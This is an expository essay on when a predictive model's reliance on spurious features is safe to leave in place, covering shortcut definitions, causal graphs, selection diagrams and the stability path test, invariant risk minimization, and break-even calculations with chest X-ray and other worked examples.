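# When a model's reliance on spurious features is safe to leave in place

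## What a spurious feature is and what "safe" means

A predictive model estimates one fact about a case, called the label, from other facts about the case, called features. Developers fit the model to training data, which are cases whose labels they already know. In deployment, people use the model on new cases. Fitting favours any feature that correlates with the label in the training data, whatever the reason. Some of these are features the developers intended the model to use. Others reflect how somebody gathered the data, or a regularity in the world that has little to do with the task, and a model can come to depend on them heavily.

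*A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022) gives a medical example. A developer trains a model to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays taken at four hospitals. The developer wants it to use lung opacity, the cloudiness of infected lungs, as a physician would. But some of the hospitals treat more COVID-19 patients than others, and each hospital's X-rays carry its own watermark. The model can score well by associating the watermarks with the disease, but this association doesn't help at a fifth hospital with a different watermark or none.

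The example simplifies a real case. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained neural networks on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another, as the builders of several published COVID-19 detectors had done. The networks did well on new images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain. The team then swapped the laterality markers (small marks showing left and right) between a positive and a negative image, and the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker.

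Bellamy and colleagues would crop the watermark out before training. But the watermark stays informative if the model is used only at the four hospitals and each hospital keeps its watermark and its share of the COVID-19 patients. When can a model keep using such a feature, and how could anyone know in advance?

An environment is one setting that produces data, such as a hospital, a region or a period. The same hospital in two different winters can count as two environments. Distribution shift is any difference between the probabilities that generated the training data and those in deployment. A model's risk in environment $e$ is its average loss there:

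$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\left[\ell(y, f(x))\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the features, $y$ the label and $P_e$ the probability distribution in that environment. The loss $\ell$ measures how bad the estimate $f(x)$ is when the true label is $y$.

Suppose 1,000 patients pass through the four hospitals. Half of the X-rays carry the watermark of the main COVID-19 hospital, and 450 of those 500 patients have the disease. Only 50 of the other 500 do. A model that uses only the watermark gets 100 patients wrong, so with a loss of 1 per error its risk is 0.1. In a fifth hospital with no watermarks, where 30% of patients have COVID-19, the same model predicts that nobody has the disease. It misses every sick patient, so its risk there is 0.3.

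### Causal graphs and open paths

A causal graph shows each variable as a node, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the watermark case, one arrow runs from COVID-19 to lung opacity. Another runs from COVID-19 to the admitting hospital, because the illness affects which hospital admits a patient, and a third runs from the hospital to the watermark, because the hospital determines the mark.

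Two variables can also be correlated when neither affects the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the phase of the moon, which is a common cause of the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Lighting the beach with floodlights would not change the tides, but a model that estimated the tides from moonlight might do fairly well.

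A collider is the reverse, a variable that two arrows point into. For example, COVID-19 and a broken leg can each bring a person to hospital. The two may be unrelated in the whole population, but among admitted patients, not having a broken leg makes COVID-19 more likely, since something must have brought the person in. Looking only at cases with one value of a variable is called "conditioning" on it. Here, conditioning on hospital admission creates an association that did not exist before. Conditioning on a common cause, or on the middle variable of a chain, instead removes the association it produces.

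Together, these rules define an open path. A path between two variables can follow arrows in either direction, and it is open if the analyst has conditioned on every collider along it (or on something the collider affects) and on none of its other variables. The variables at the two ends of an open path should be statistically associated.

Looking only at one hospital's patients in effect conditions on the hospital, which closes the path from COVID-19 to the watermark. The watermark therefore cannot help tell that hospital's sick patients from its healthy ones. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) report results that fit this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of images showed pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured performance by AUC,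 the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on the pooled images reached 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals together, but a doctor working in just one of them would have had a model with an AUC of only 0.805 at Mount Sinai or 0.733 at NIH.

Bellamy and colleagues sort features by their open paths to the label. Lung opacity is a "non-shortcut feature" because all of its open paths are conserved, meaning that they exist in both training and deployment. The watermark is a "shortcut feature" because at least one of its open paths is not conserved. The number of ribs is irrelevant because it has no open path to COVID-19. Given enough data, a model learns to ignore irrelevant features, but it cannot learn to separate opacity from the watermark,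 since both predict the label in training. Bellamy and colleagues conclude that separating them requires causal knowledge from outside the data.

In the watermark example, the path that breaks runs from label to feature, but it may also run through a common cause that is present in training and missing in deployment. Or the feature may affect the label only in training. For example, a crowded ward might spread infection until the hospital fixes its ventilation.

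Their most useful point here is that the classification depends on the intended deployment settings. The watermark is a shortcut feature if those settings include a fifth hospital, but it meets the definition of a non-shortcut feature if they include only the original four and nothing in them changes. The scheme lacks a quantitative account of "conserved", as they acknowledge. For example, if the city moves its COVID-19 ward from one of the four hospitals to another, every arrow in the diagram stays the same, but the watermark associated with COVID-19 now belongs to a hospital without the ward.

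### A definition that does not presume failure

Much of the literature defines a shortcut by its failure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but "fail to transfer to more challenging testing conditions". *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalizes this by splitting the input into two parts and defining the spurious part as the one whose distribution, given the label, differs between training and test. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) note that the field still has no unified definition and offer one in which shortcuts are "easy to learn yet ultimately misleading". In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues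 (2024) more cautiously say only that such correlations tend to change when real-world data shift.

If failure is part of the definition of a shortcut, then every shortcut is unsafe to leave in place by definition, whatever the evidence from hospitals. The definition also excludes some unwanted reliance. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in how patients were positioned, which their networks exploited, carried over from one data source to the other. Some of the networks' success at new hospitals may therefore have come from cues that no radiologist would accept. Under this definition, those cues would not count as shortcuts until they stopped working.

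*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) instead goes by what the designers intended, calling a correlation spurious if it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to the intended task. Its running example is a model that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. The lake behind a bird is spurious if the task is to judge by the bird's own characteristics, but relevant if the task is to judge by habitat, in which case the bird's features are spurious. The paper also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, and so have a reason to recur, from those that sampling introduced. Waterbirds appearing on water are an example of the first kind, and a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures is an example of the second.

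From here on, a spurious feature is an input that predicts the label in training through a link the designers did not intend the model to use. A shortcut is a model's learned reliance on such a feature, and a core feature is an input the designers did intend it to use. These definitions don't depend on whether the link will last, so a spurious feature may keep predicting the label for years, while a core feature may stop predicting it if, for instance, a new variant of a disease leaves the lungs clear.

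Defining spurious features by the developer's intentions has a drawback, because intentions are often vague and two developers can disagree about the same feature. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers to see why they called a correlation spurious. Failure to generalize came up in 44% of the papers, irrelevance to the task in 36%, harm in 28% and difference from human judgment in 18%. Only 4% used a causal definition, although that is the usual one in statistics. But people can debate intentions before deployment, whereas to apply a definition based on failure they have to wait for the model to fail or assume that it will.

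### Two other ways of sorting spurious features

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, divide features by what they contribute to the label. In film reviews the word "Titanic" may go along with praise, for example because search engines return positive reviews of famous films. Swap in another title and the sentiment stays the same. The word "not" is different. Whether one sentence contradicts another can turn on it, though "not" alone proves nothing. Joshi and colleagues express the difference with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if someone replaced the word:

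$$PN = P\left(Y_{w'} \neq y \mid w, c, y\right)$$

Here $w$ is the word, $c$ the rest of the text and $y$ the label, and a prime marks any other word or label. $Y_{w'}$ is the label the text would have had with another word in that place. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the word into a text that lacks both the word and the label would produce the label:

$$PS = P\left(Y_{w} = y \mid w', c, y'\right)$$

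Under one definition, a feature is spurious to the extent that its average sufficiency falls short of 1. Its proponents acknowledge that this could make nearly every word spurious. "Titanic" is low on both sufficiency and necessity. "Not" is also low on sufficiency but high on necessity, so even an ideal reader has to use it.

The difference matters in practice when a feature is removed. Joshi and colleagues erased two features from a language model's internal representation. Erasing a meaningless punctuation mark barely changed accuracy, while erasing the word overlap between two sentences, which is needed in context, cut it sharply. Their case also shows why the definition above refers to a link. In the training data, "not" is linked to contradiction both by its meaning and by a habit of the crowdworkers who wrote the examples, who tended to produce contradictions by negating the first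 sentence. The designers want only the first link, but both involve the same word.

This sorting helps to decide whether removal makes sense, but not whether a feature will keep predicting the label. For example, "Titanic" is causally irrelevant to sentiment, but it would still predict sentiment as long as the reviews came through the same search engine.

*Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) classifies spurious features by how easily a model learns them. A spurious feature is "harmful" for a given model if breaking its link with the label in the training data would make the label harder for that model to predict, and "benign" otherwise. In one experiment, each image had a garment in the lower half as the core feature and a second picture in the upper half that matched the label perfectly in training. When the upper picture was an airplane or a car, which is harder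 to learn than a coat or a dress, the network ignored it and scored 98.95% with the upper half blanked out. When the upper picture was a simple handwritten digit, the network relied on it and scored 50.75% on the same test, about chance. The same feature can also be harmful for one model and benign for another. For example, a white patch whose position gives away the label is harmful only for a network that is sensitive to position.

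These results concern whether a model will come to rely on a shortcut, while safety in deployment depends on what happens once it does. Murali and colleagues stipulate that the spurious feature has no correlation with the label at test time, so reliance on it is harmful in their set-up. Without that assumption, reliance need not cause harm. The network that relied on digits scored 99.95% on new images in which the digits still matched the garments, and it would keep doing so wherever the match persisted. A model hardly uses a feature that is benign in their sense, so there is no reliance to leave in place.

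### Three meanings of "safe"

People who call a shortcut safe may mean any of three claims, and a model can satisfy one but not another. Each claim requires a list of environments, written $E$ below. Bell and Wang found that papers rarely specify which distributions a correlation should generalize to. They also point out that every correlation would be spurious if it had to generalize to all possible distributions.

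The relation between the features and the label is stable when the probability of the label given the features, $P_e(y \mid x)$, is the same in every environment in $E$. Selection diagrams, which are causal graphs that mark whatever may differ between environments, provide a test for this.

A model that relies on a stable spurious feature may still not be useful. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, which shows up on X-rays. Zech and colleagues warn that a model could learn to detect the drain, generalize well because the practice is common, and still miss the emergency patient who has no drain yet. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. When they tested MedCLIP, a model pre-trained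 on medical images and reports, the gap was much smaller, with AUCs of 0.840 and 0.812. They still saw signs of the drain shortcut in MedCLIP's later layers, though some of their drain labels were wrong.

**The risk stays under a limit.** Here the relation may drift, provided that the worst case is tolerable:

$$\max_{e \in E} R_e(f) \le r$$

The choice of the limit $r$ depends on how serious an error would be. The maximum can also run over groups of cases within one environment. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a study of AI agents that pick the wrong tool because of an irrelevant cue, forms a group for each combination of label and spurious attribute and compares the average risk with the risk in the worst group. The crude watermark model above had an average risk of 0.1, but its risk was 1 among COVID-19 patients without the watermark because it missed all 50.

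**Keeping the feature beats the available alternatives.** This claim compares the model as it stands with one that lacks the feature or uses it differently:

$$R_e(f_{\text{keep}}) \le R_e(f_{\text{alternative}})$$

Whether a model does better with the feature or without it can change between environments, and the break-even point is the strength of the feature–label link at which the answer changes. Zech and colleagues ran an experiment close to this comparison. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, held overall pneumonia at 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, knowing the hospital didn't help predict pneumonia, and the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from a third, in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC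 rose to 0.899 on images from those two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images. The Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the margins of error there are wide. A model that uses the feature can also do better than the version without it and still exceed the limit on risk, in which case neither version is fit to use.

The alternative to a model that relies on a spurious feature has to be one that somebody can build. Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer*, tried to make a network's internal features uninformative about the hospital. A simple classifier could identify the hospital from those features 98.9% of the time before the attempt and 85.0% afterwards, where guessing gives 50%. The average AUC for pneumonia on a third, unseen collection fell from 0.780 to 0.724, and its spread across three training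 runs grew almost fivefold. The AUC rose from 0.731 to 0.800 on another set of images, but that set had only eight pneumonia cases.

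## Testing stability with a selection diagram

Nobody can measure in advance whether a predictive relation will be stable, because people will use the model in new environments, such as future winters or hospitals that have not yet adopted it. A selection diagram lets an analyst derive the answer from assumptions about what may change and what will not. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim devised these diagrams to decide when the result of an experiment in one population also holds in another.

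### From Los Angeles to New York

In *External Validity* (2014), Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a randomized trial in Los Angeles that measures how a treatment $X$ affects an outcome $Y$ at each age $Z$. They write the result as $P(y \mid do(x), z)$, where $do(x)$ means that the experimenters set the treatment instead of letting people choose it. New York has an older population. If the treatment works the same way at each age in both cities, its effect in New York (marked with an asterisk) is

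$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

Suppose that 80% of younger patients and 50% of older ones recover under the treatment. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are younger, 71% recover there. If 40% of people in New York are younger, the formula gives 62%. We take the recovery rate for each age group from the trial and need only the age distribution from New York.

A quantity in a new environment is transportable if the data at hand and the assumed diagram determine its value, whatever the unknown details of the mechanisms. It is directly transportable if its value is the same in both environments, so it needs no recalculation. In this example, the recovery rate at each age is directly transportable. The city-wide rate is also transportable, but it must be recalculated with the formula.

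Now suppose that neither study recorded age, and that $Z$ is language proficiency, which is correlated with age but affects neither the treatment nor the outcome. Proficiency scores differ between New York and Los Angeles. The two cities may have the same age distribution, with New Yorkers learning the language earlier. In that case, the city-wide effect from Los Angeles carries over unchanged, and reweighting it by proficiency would introduce an error. Or New Yorkers may be older, in which case the Los Angeles result needs adjusting. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that we cannot distinguish these cases from the recorded data. The right calculation depends on what caused the scores to differ.

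Even where the city-wide effect carries over, the effect at a given proficiency score does not, because New Yorkers and Angelenos with the same score probably differ in age. A model that relies on a proxy likewise depends on the link between the proxy and the variable it stands in for, and that link can change even if nothing else does.

A study that can't be used as a whole may still have usable parts. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) shows how to combine several studies by taking from each only the parts that its selection diagram justifies using. For instance, a study whose mix of ages differs from the target population's can still help estimate the outcome at each age.

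### Drawing the diagram

The analyst begins with a causal graph that both environments share, including any important variables that nobody recorded. Each variable $V_i$ has a mechanism, which is the process that sets its value from its direct causes and chance:

$$v_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i)$$

Here $pa_i$ stands for the values of the direct causes and $u_i$ for everything outside the graph, including chance. The analyst then adds selection nodes, usually drawn as squares and labelled $S$. A selection node points into every variable for which $f_i$, or the distribution of $u_i$, might differ between the environments. Each value $s$ of $S$ stands for one environment, so $P(y \mid z, s)$ is the relation between features and label in that environment.

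Leaving a node out is a stronger commitment than drawing one, because an analyst who draws no node into a variable assumes that its mechanism is the same everywhere. For this reason, Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, call the diagram a "carrier of invariance claims". The variable may still be more common in one place than another. A hospital with more COVID-19 patients will have more X-rays showing lung opacity even if the disease causes opacity in the same way everywhere, and the arrow from disease to opacity already accounts for that. An analyst who has no reason to think that the environments share any mechanism must put a node on every variable, and then nothing learned in one environment carries over to the other.

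In the watermark example, the analyst places the selection nodes by going through the variables one at a time. The hospital needs a node if the city might move its COVID-19 ward. The watermark needs one if a hospital might change its mark or if a fifth hospital might start using the model. The disease needs one if the share of patients with COVID-19 might change for outside reasons.

### The path test

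Pearl and Bareinboim mention that their method also applies to findings from purely observational studies. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, develop this for predictive models. They define stability as the predictive counterpart of direct transportability, and they insist on the direct kind because a developer often has no data from the places where the model will end up, and so nothing to recalculate with. Their test uses the rules for open paths from the previous section, with the selection nodes treated as ordinary variables:

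1. List the features $Z$ that the model uses, and no others.
2. Trace every path from each selection node $S$ to the label $Y$, following arrows in either direction.
3. Check whether conditioning on $Z$ leaves any of these paths open.
4. If every path is closed, conclude that the relation is stable:

$$P(Y \mid Z) = P(Y \mid Z, S)$$

If only the location of the COVID-19 ward may change, the selection node points into the hospital, and the path to the label is $S \rightarrow \text{hospital} \leftarrow \text{COVID-19}$. The hospital is a collider on this path. A model that uses both opacity and the watermark does not take the hospital as an input, but the hospital determines the watermark, so using the watermark opens the path. The relation then fails, even though every arrow in the graph remains after the move. If the developers crop out the watermark, the path closes and a model that uses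 opacity alone passes. The model with the watermark also passes if the analyst can defend a diagram with no selection nodes.

A relation that passes the test is the same in every environment the diagram allows. If a relation fails, it will differ between environments for some mechanisms that fit the diagram, but it may differ very little or not at all for the mechanisms that actually exist. How much it can differ is a separate problem, which *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) approaches by bounding a classifier's average loss in the new environment.

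The result of the test depends on which features the model uses. *Equilibrium Causal Digital Twins* (2026) gives the diagram $S \rightarrow X \rightarrow Y$, where the relation is stable for a model that uses $X$ but can shift if the model drops $X$. Suppose that elevation affects temperature, temperature determines whether a species can live at a site, and a warming climate changes the temperature at each elevation. A model that uses temperature, with or without elevation, passes. A model that uses elevation alone fails because its inputs don't block the path from the selection node through temperature to the species.

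The same paper states a condition that one cannot check from the diagram. Any combination of feature values that occurs in the new environment must also have been possible in the old one. Otherwise, even if the relation is the same in both environments, the training data may contain nothing from which to estimate it for the new combinations.

A model's risk can differ between hospitals even when the relation between a feature and the label is stable. Suppose that at every hospital, 50% of patients with one feature value have a disease, and 5% of patients with another value do. Even the best possible model errs on 50% of the first group and 5% of the second, so its risk is higher at a hospital that sees mostly the first group.

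### A common cause, a changing feature and a changing label

Bell and Wang's example of the moon gives a spurious feature that can pass:

$$\text{brightness} \leftarrow \text{moon} \rightarrow \text{tides}$$

Assume that all three mechanisms are the same on every beach where people will use the model. The beaches do differ in how many visitors they get at night, which depends on brightness and on local habits. The selection node therefore points into the number of visitors, and the only path to the label is

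$$S \rightarrow \text{visitors} \leftarrow \text{brightness} \leftarrow \text{moon} \rightarrow \text{tides}$$

A model that estimates the tides from brightness passes the test, even though brightness has no effect on the tides. The path is blocked in two places: at the number of visitors, a collider the model doesn't use, and at brightness, which it does use. A model that used only the number of visitors would fail, because it would condition on the collider and leave the rest of the path open. Adding visitors to a model that already uses brightness does no harm, because brightness still blocks the path.

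This verdict also requires the distribution of the common cause to stay fixed. The moon keeps its schedule, but many common causes do not. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) studies an unrecorded cause $U$ that affects both the features and the label and whose distribution varies between environments. The prediction then has one part that varies and one that does not:

$$P_e(y \mid z) = \sum_u P_e(u \mid z)\, P(y \mid z, u)$$

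The last factor, the step from the features and the hidden cause to the label, is the same in every environment, but the inference from the features back to the hidden cause varies. In the diagram, the path $S \rightarrow U \rightarrow Y$ stays open because the model cannot condition on $U$, which nobody recorded.

Now let some of the beaches install floodlights. The mechanism for brightness varies, so the selection node points into brightness itself and the path becomes

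$$S \rightarrow \text{brightness} \leftarrow \text{moon} \rightarrow \text{tides}$$

Brightness is now a collider, and the model conditions on it by using it as a feature. This opens the path, so the relation fails the stability test. A bright night is weaker evidence of a full moon on a floodlit beach. Brightness passed the test before, and the link through the moon is intact, but brightness now has another source of variation, which differs from beach to beach.

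Subbaswamy and colleagues work through a medical case with this structure. A model diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking, which nobody recorded, raises the risk of lung cancer and of heart disease, for which doctors prescribe aspirin. Aspirin also relieves chest pain. Prescribing habits differ between hospitals, so the selection node points into aspirin. Using aspirin as a feature opens the path $S \rightarrow \text{aspirin} \leftarrow \text{smoking} \rightarrow \text{cancer}$. Using chest pain opens it too, because aspirin affects chest pain. The only set of features that passes the test is the empty one, which would give every patient the same probability of cancer. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore propose the surgery estimator, which keeps such features and changes how the model uses them.

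Deleting a feature because it has a selection node can make a stable model unstable. Suppose the hospitals begin to record smoking. By the rules above, a model that uses smoking, aspirin and chest pain passes, since smoking closes one path and aspirin closes the other. If the developers then removed aspirin because prescribing varies, the model would fail, because chest pain would still be affected by the prescribing policy and the model could no longer account for that effect.

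In the remaining kind of diagram, the mechanism of the label varies, so the selection node points directly into $Y$. No choice of features can block this path, because there is no variable between the two nodes. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that no stable feature set exists in this situation. The situation is common in medicine, because the frequency of diseases changes, and it affects core features as much as spurious ones.

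Consider a clinical sign $Z$ that the disease causes, in the diagram $S \rightarrow Y \rightarrow Z$. The sign appears in 90% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and in 10% of those without it (its false positive rate). These two figures make up $P(Z \mid Y)$, and they are stable, because conditioning on the disease closes the path from the selection node to the sign. The model needs the reverse probability, which also depends on how common the disease is:

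$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{sign}) = \frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)}$$

Here $p$ is the prevalence, the share of patients with the disease. At a prevalence of 50%, 45 of every 100 patients have both the disease and the sign, and 5 have the sign without the disease, so 90% of patients with the sign have the disease. At a prevalence of 5%, 4.5 of every 100 patients have both, and 9.5 have the sign without the disease, so the share falls to about 32%. For patients with the sign at the second hospital, a model fitted at the first would predict almost three times the true probability of disease, although the biology is the same at both.

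The relation in this example is unstable but transportable. Anyone who knows the prevalence at the second hospital can put it into the formula and get the right answer. A model that fails the path test therefore can't be used unchanged, but it may still work after an adjustment.

### When nobody knows the diagram

Data from several settings can partly substitute for the diagram. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, propose fitting models to data from different settings and keeping all the models that predict equally well in each. With high probability, these include the model based on the label's true causes. The method, known as invariant causal prediction, assumes that those causes produce the label in the same way in every setting, which means that no selection node points into $Y$ in the selection diagram.

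Peters and colleagues want to find causes, but a developer can make the same comparison to check a spurious feature. The developer uses the hospital or the year in place of $S$ and tests whether $P(Y \mid Z)$ differs between its values. A clear difference refutes stability, and the developer doesn't need a diagram to see it. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the test covers only the changes that occurred among the sampled environments. If none of the beaches in the data has floodlights, brightness will pass the test, even though the data can't show what floodlights would do.

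In an X-ray or a photograph the features do not come as a ready-made list, so the developer cannot try out one set after another. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, has the model learn its own features under a constraint. It looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input and a classifier $\beta$ on top of it such that the same classifier is the best one in every training environment:

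$$\min_{\Phi,\,\beta}\ \frac{1}{|E_{\text{train}}|}\sum_{e} R_e(\Phi, \beta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \beta \in \arg\min_{\beta'} R_e(\Phi, \beta') \ \text{ for every } e \in E_{\text{train}}$$

If a feature's link with the label varies across environments, each environment would need a different classifier to use it, so the constraint should exclude that feature. The constrained problem is very hard to solve, so in practice developers add a penalty that grows as the shared classifier moves away from the best one for each environment.

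*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) examines when this works. In its mathematical model, the input is a mixture of invariant features, whose relation with the label is the same in every environment, and "environmental" features, whose relation with the label varies between environments. When the mixing is linear, IRM recovers exactly the invariant features if there are more training environments than dimensions of environmental features. If there are fewer environments than dimensions, or the same number, IRM's solution relies on environmental features. In that case, some predictor that uses only environmental features even has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor.

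A small example shows why. Code the label as $+1$ for sick and $-1$ for healthy, and suppose that two cues in an X-ray each equal a multiple of the label plus noise with the same distribution in every hospital. The multipliers are 1 and 2 in hospital A, and 3 and 1 in hospital B, so neither cue is invariant. But the first cue plus twice the second equals 5 times the label in both hospitals, plus noise with the same distribution, so the combination looks invariant. In a third hospital where the multipliers are $-1$ and $-1$, the combination equals $-3$ times the label plus noise and points to the wrong diagnosis for most patients. Including that hospital in the training data would have shown that the combination isn't invariant, but if there were a third cue, a different combination could look invariant across all three hospitals.

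Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from each environment, so collecting data from more patients at the same hospitals would not help. They also expect that, for complex data, environmental features will usually have far more dimensions than there are environments. Developers with X-rays from four hospitals are in that position because many markers, positions and scanner settings can differ.

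Their result for non-linear mixing is worse. They construct a predictor that nearly satisfies the IRM objective and behaves almost exactly like the invariant one on the training distribution. In an environment far enough from those sampled, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model on nearly all cases, and its accuracy is close to zero where the environmental links are reversed. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not how often training will find it. Still, a developer cannot tell from good invariance scores which of the two predictors training has produced.

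Experiments, where possible, provide another kind of evidence. In *Transportability Without Graphs*, Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2026) choose which variables to adjust for when moving a treatment effect by checking which choice makes the experimental data most probable, given the observational data. In simulated and partly simulated data, the method correctly detected when an effect would not transport. However, it applies to treatment effects, and few developers of predictive models have such experimental data.

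### The diagram is itself an assumption

An obvious objection to the path test is that developers can use it to learn whether a feature will keep working only if they already know which mechanisms will keep working. Data alone cannot supply the diagram. Park and Lee (2026) note in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* that observational data generally fit more than one causal graph, and in the language-proficiency example, two diagrams can fit all the recorded data and still require different calculations. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that knowing which mechanisms two populations share is more demanding than knowing the causal graph of either one.

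They reply that everyone who applies a result somewhere new makes such assumptions, whether or not they draw them in a diagram. They complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", since a general warning about new populations is safer than a definite statement that someone can attack. They also think the required knowledge is similar to what any causal analysis of observational data needs. Researchers can check some of this knowledge against data, because a diagram often implies that certain variables are independent once others are known. Data that contradict this count against the diagram.

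The reply justifies drawing diagrams, but it doesn't justify leaving out any particular node. A developer might leave out the node on the hospital because the city has signed a ten-year lease on its COVID-19 ward, which is a reason others can examine. If the developer leaves it out only because nothing has changed so far, the only evidence is what an invariance test would give. The diagram is useful in practice because it isolates such reasons. The analyst can add the missing nodes back one at a time and see which of them overturn the verdict. For the watermark, the nodes that do so are those on the hospital, the watermark and the disease, and hospital managers can provide useful information about at least the first two.

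A more recent method, from *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026), replaces the yes-or-no answer with an interval for the quantity in the new environment. It still requires the true graph or an accurate estimate of it, and so far covers only linear models.

### Environments that do not share the same variables

The discussion so far assumes that both environments share one causal graph, with the same variables and arrows. Real sites often record different variables, or the same variable on different scales. *Distributional Treatment Effect Transportability across Heterogeneous Sites* (2025) considers two hospitals, only the first of which has tried a treatment. The method learns a transformation that maps data on the first hospital's untreated patients to data on the second's, then applies it to the first hospital's treated patients.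 This requires treated patients to differ between the sites in the same way as untreated patients, which may not be the case, according to the paper.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, go further and let the label have different causes in the two environments. In their simplest example, every variable is a digit from 0 to 9. The label is $X_1 - X_2$ in the training environment and $X_3 - X_2$ in the new one, with occasional random errors in both. The subtraction wraps around, so $2 - 5$ gives 7. No set of features has the same relation with the label in both environments, so every set would fail the path test and any invariance test. But the mechanism is subtraction in both environments. A developer who knows this can train a model on $X_1$ and $X_2$, give it $X_3$ in place of $X_1$ in the new environment, and predict well without any labelled cases from that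 environment.

The number of variables can also differ between environments. In another of their examples, the training environment has separate mechanisms that compute the larger of two numbers, the smaller one and the difference between them. The label in the new environment is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. No single training mechanism computes this, but applying the three repeatedly in the right order does. In their experiment, a predictor assembled this way came close to the best achievable accuracy.

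Jalaldoust and Bareinboim treat the diagrams as a "structured prior" that may be partly wrong. When no diagram is available, their procedure builds many candidate predictors from the training data and uses a limited number of labelled cases from the new environment to choose among them. If the new environment's mechanism has no counterpart in the training data, the developer has to learn from the new cases alone. Their main results assume that no unrecorded variable affects two recorded ones, which excludes hidden common causes like smoking in the lung cancer example.

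## How much change a shortcut can survive

A model that relies on a relation that fails the path test can still make few enough errors to be worth using. Whether it does depends on how fast its risk rises as the relation weakens and how far the relation could weaken.

### The break-even point

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) includes a simulation simple enough to work by hand. Half the cases are positive and half negative. A stable cue matches the label 75% of the time in every environment. A spurious cue matches it with probability $b$, which is 0.95 in one training environment and 0.70 in another. Among cases with the same label, the two cues are independent. In a hospital, the stable cue might be lung opacity and the spurious cue a watermark.

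A developer who pools equal amounts of data from the two environments finds that the spurious cue is right 82.5% of the time. When the cues agree, the classifier has nothing to decide. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and in the pooled data it is usually the spurious one:

$$P(\text{spurious cue right} \mid \text{disagree}) = \frac{0.825 \times 0.25}{0.825 \times 0.25 + 0.175 \times 0.75} \approx 0.61$$

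The fitted classifier therefore gives the spurious cue's answer in every case, so its accuracy in deployment is $b$. A classifier that uses only the stable cue is right 75% of the time, so the two are equally accurate when $b = 0.75$. In the simulation's test environment, where $b$ was 0.10, an ordinarily trained network got 9.9% of cases right and a network trained to use only the stable cue got 74.9%.

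A fall in $b$ from 0.95 to 0.80 would violate stability, but the classifier would be five percentage points more accurate than the stable cue. In the second training environment, however, the classifier is right 70% of the time, which is already worse than the stable cue, though the pooled average doesn't show this.

Suppose the developer believes that $b$ will be either 0.95 or 0.10 in deployment, and gives the bad case a probability of $p$. Keeping the spurious cue gains 0.20 in accuracy in the good case and loses 0.65 in the bad one, so it pays on average if

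$$(1-p)(0.95 - 0.75) > p\,(0.75 - 0.10), \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p < \frac{0.20}{0.85} \approx 0.24$$

This treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose each error does five times as much harm in the bad case, perhaps because the watermarks change during an epidemic, when nobody has time to check the model's answers. The loss then rises from 0.65 to 3.25, and the highest acceptable probability drops from 0.24 to about 0.06.

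A missed disease usually does more harm than a false alarm. Here that alone doesn't change the figure of 0.24, because each classifier errs equally often on sick and healthy patients, so giving missed cases more weight multiplies both sides of the comparison by the same factor. It does matter if the cue's failure produces only one kind of error. Suppose that in the bad case the watermark disappears and the model calls everyone healthy. The model is then right about half of the patients, and if both kinds of error are equally harmful, keeping the cue is the better choice when the bad case has a probability below 0.44. If a missed case is ten times as harmful as a false alarm and neither classifier changes its rule, that threshold falls to 0.23.

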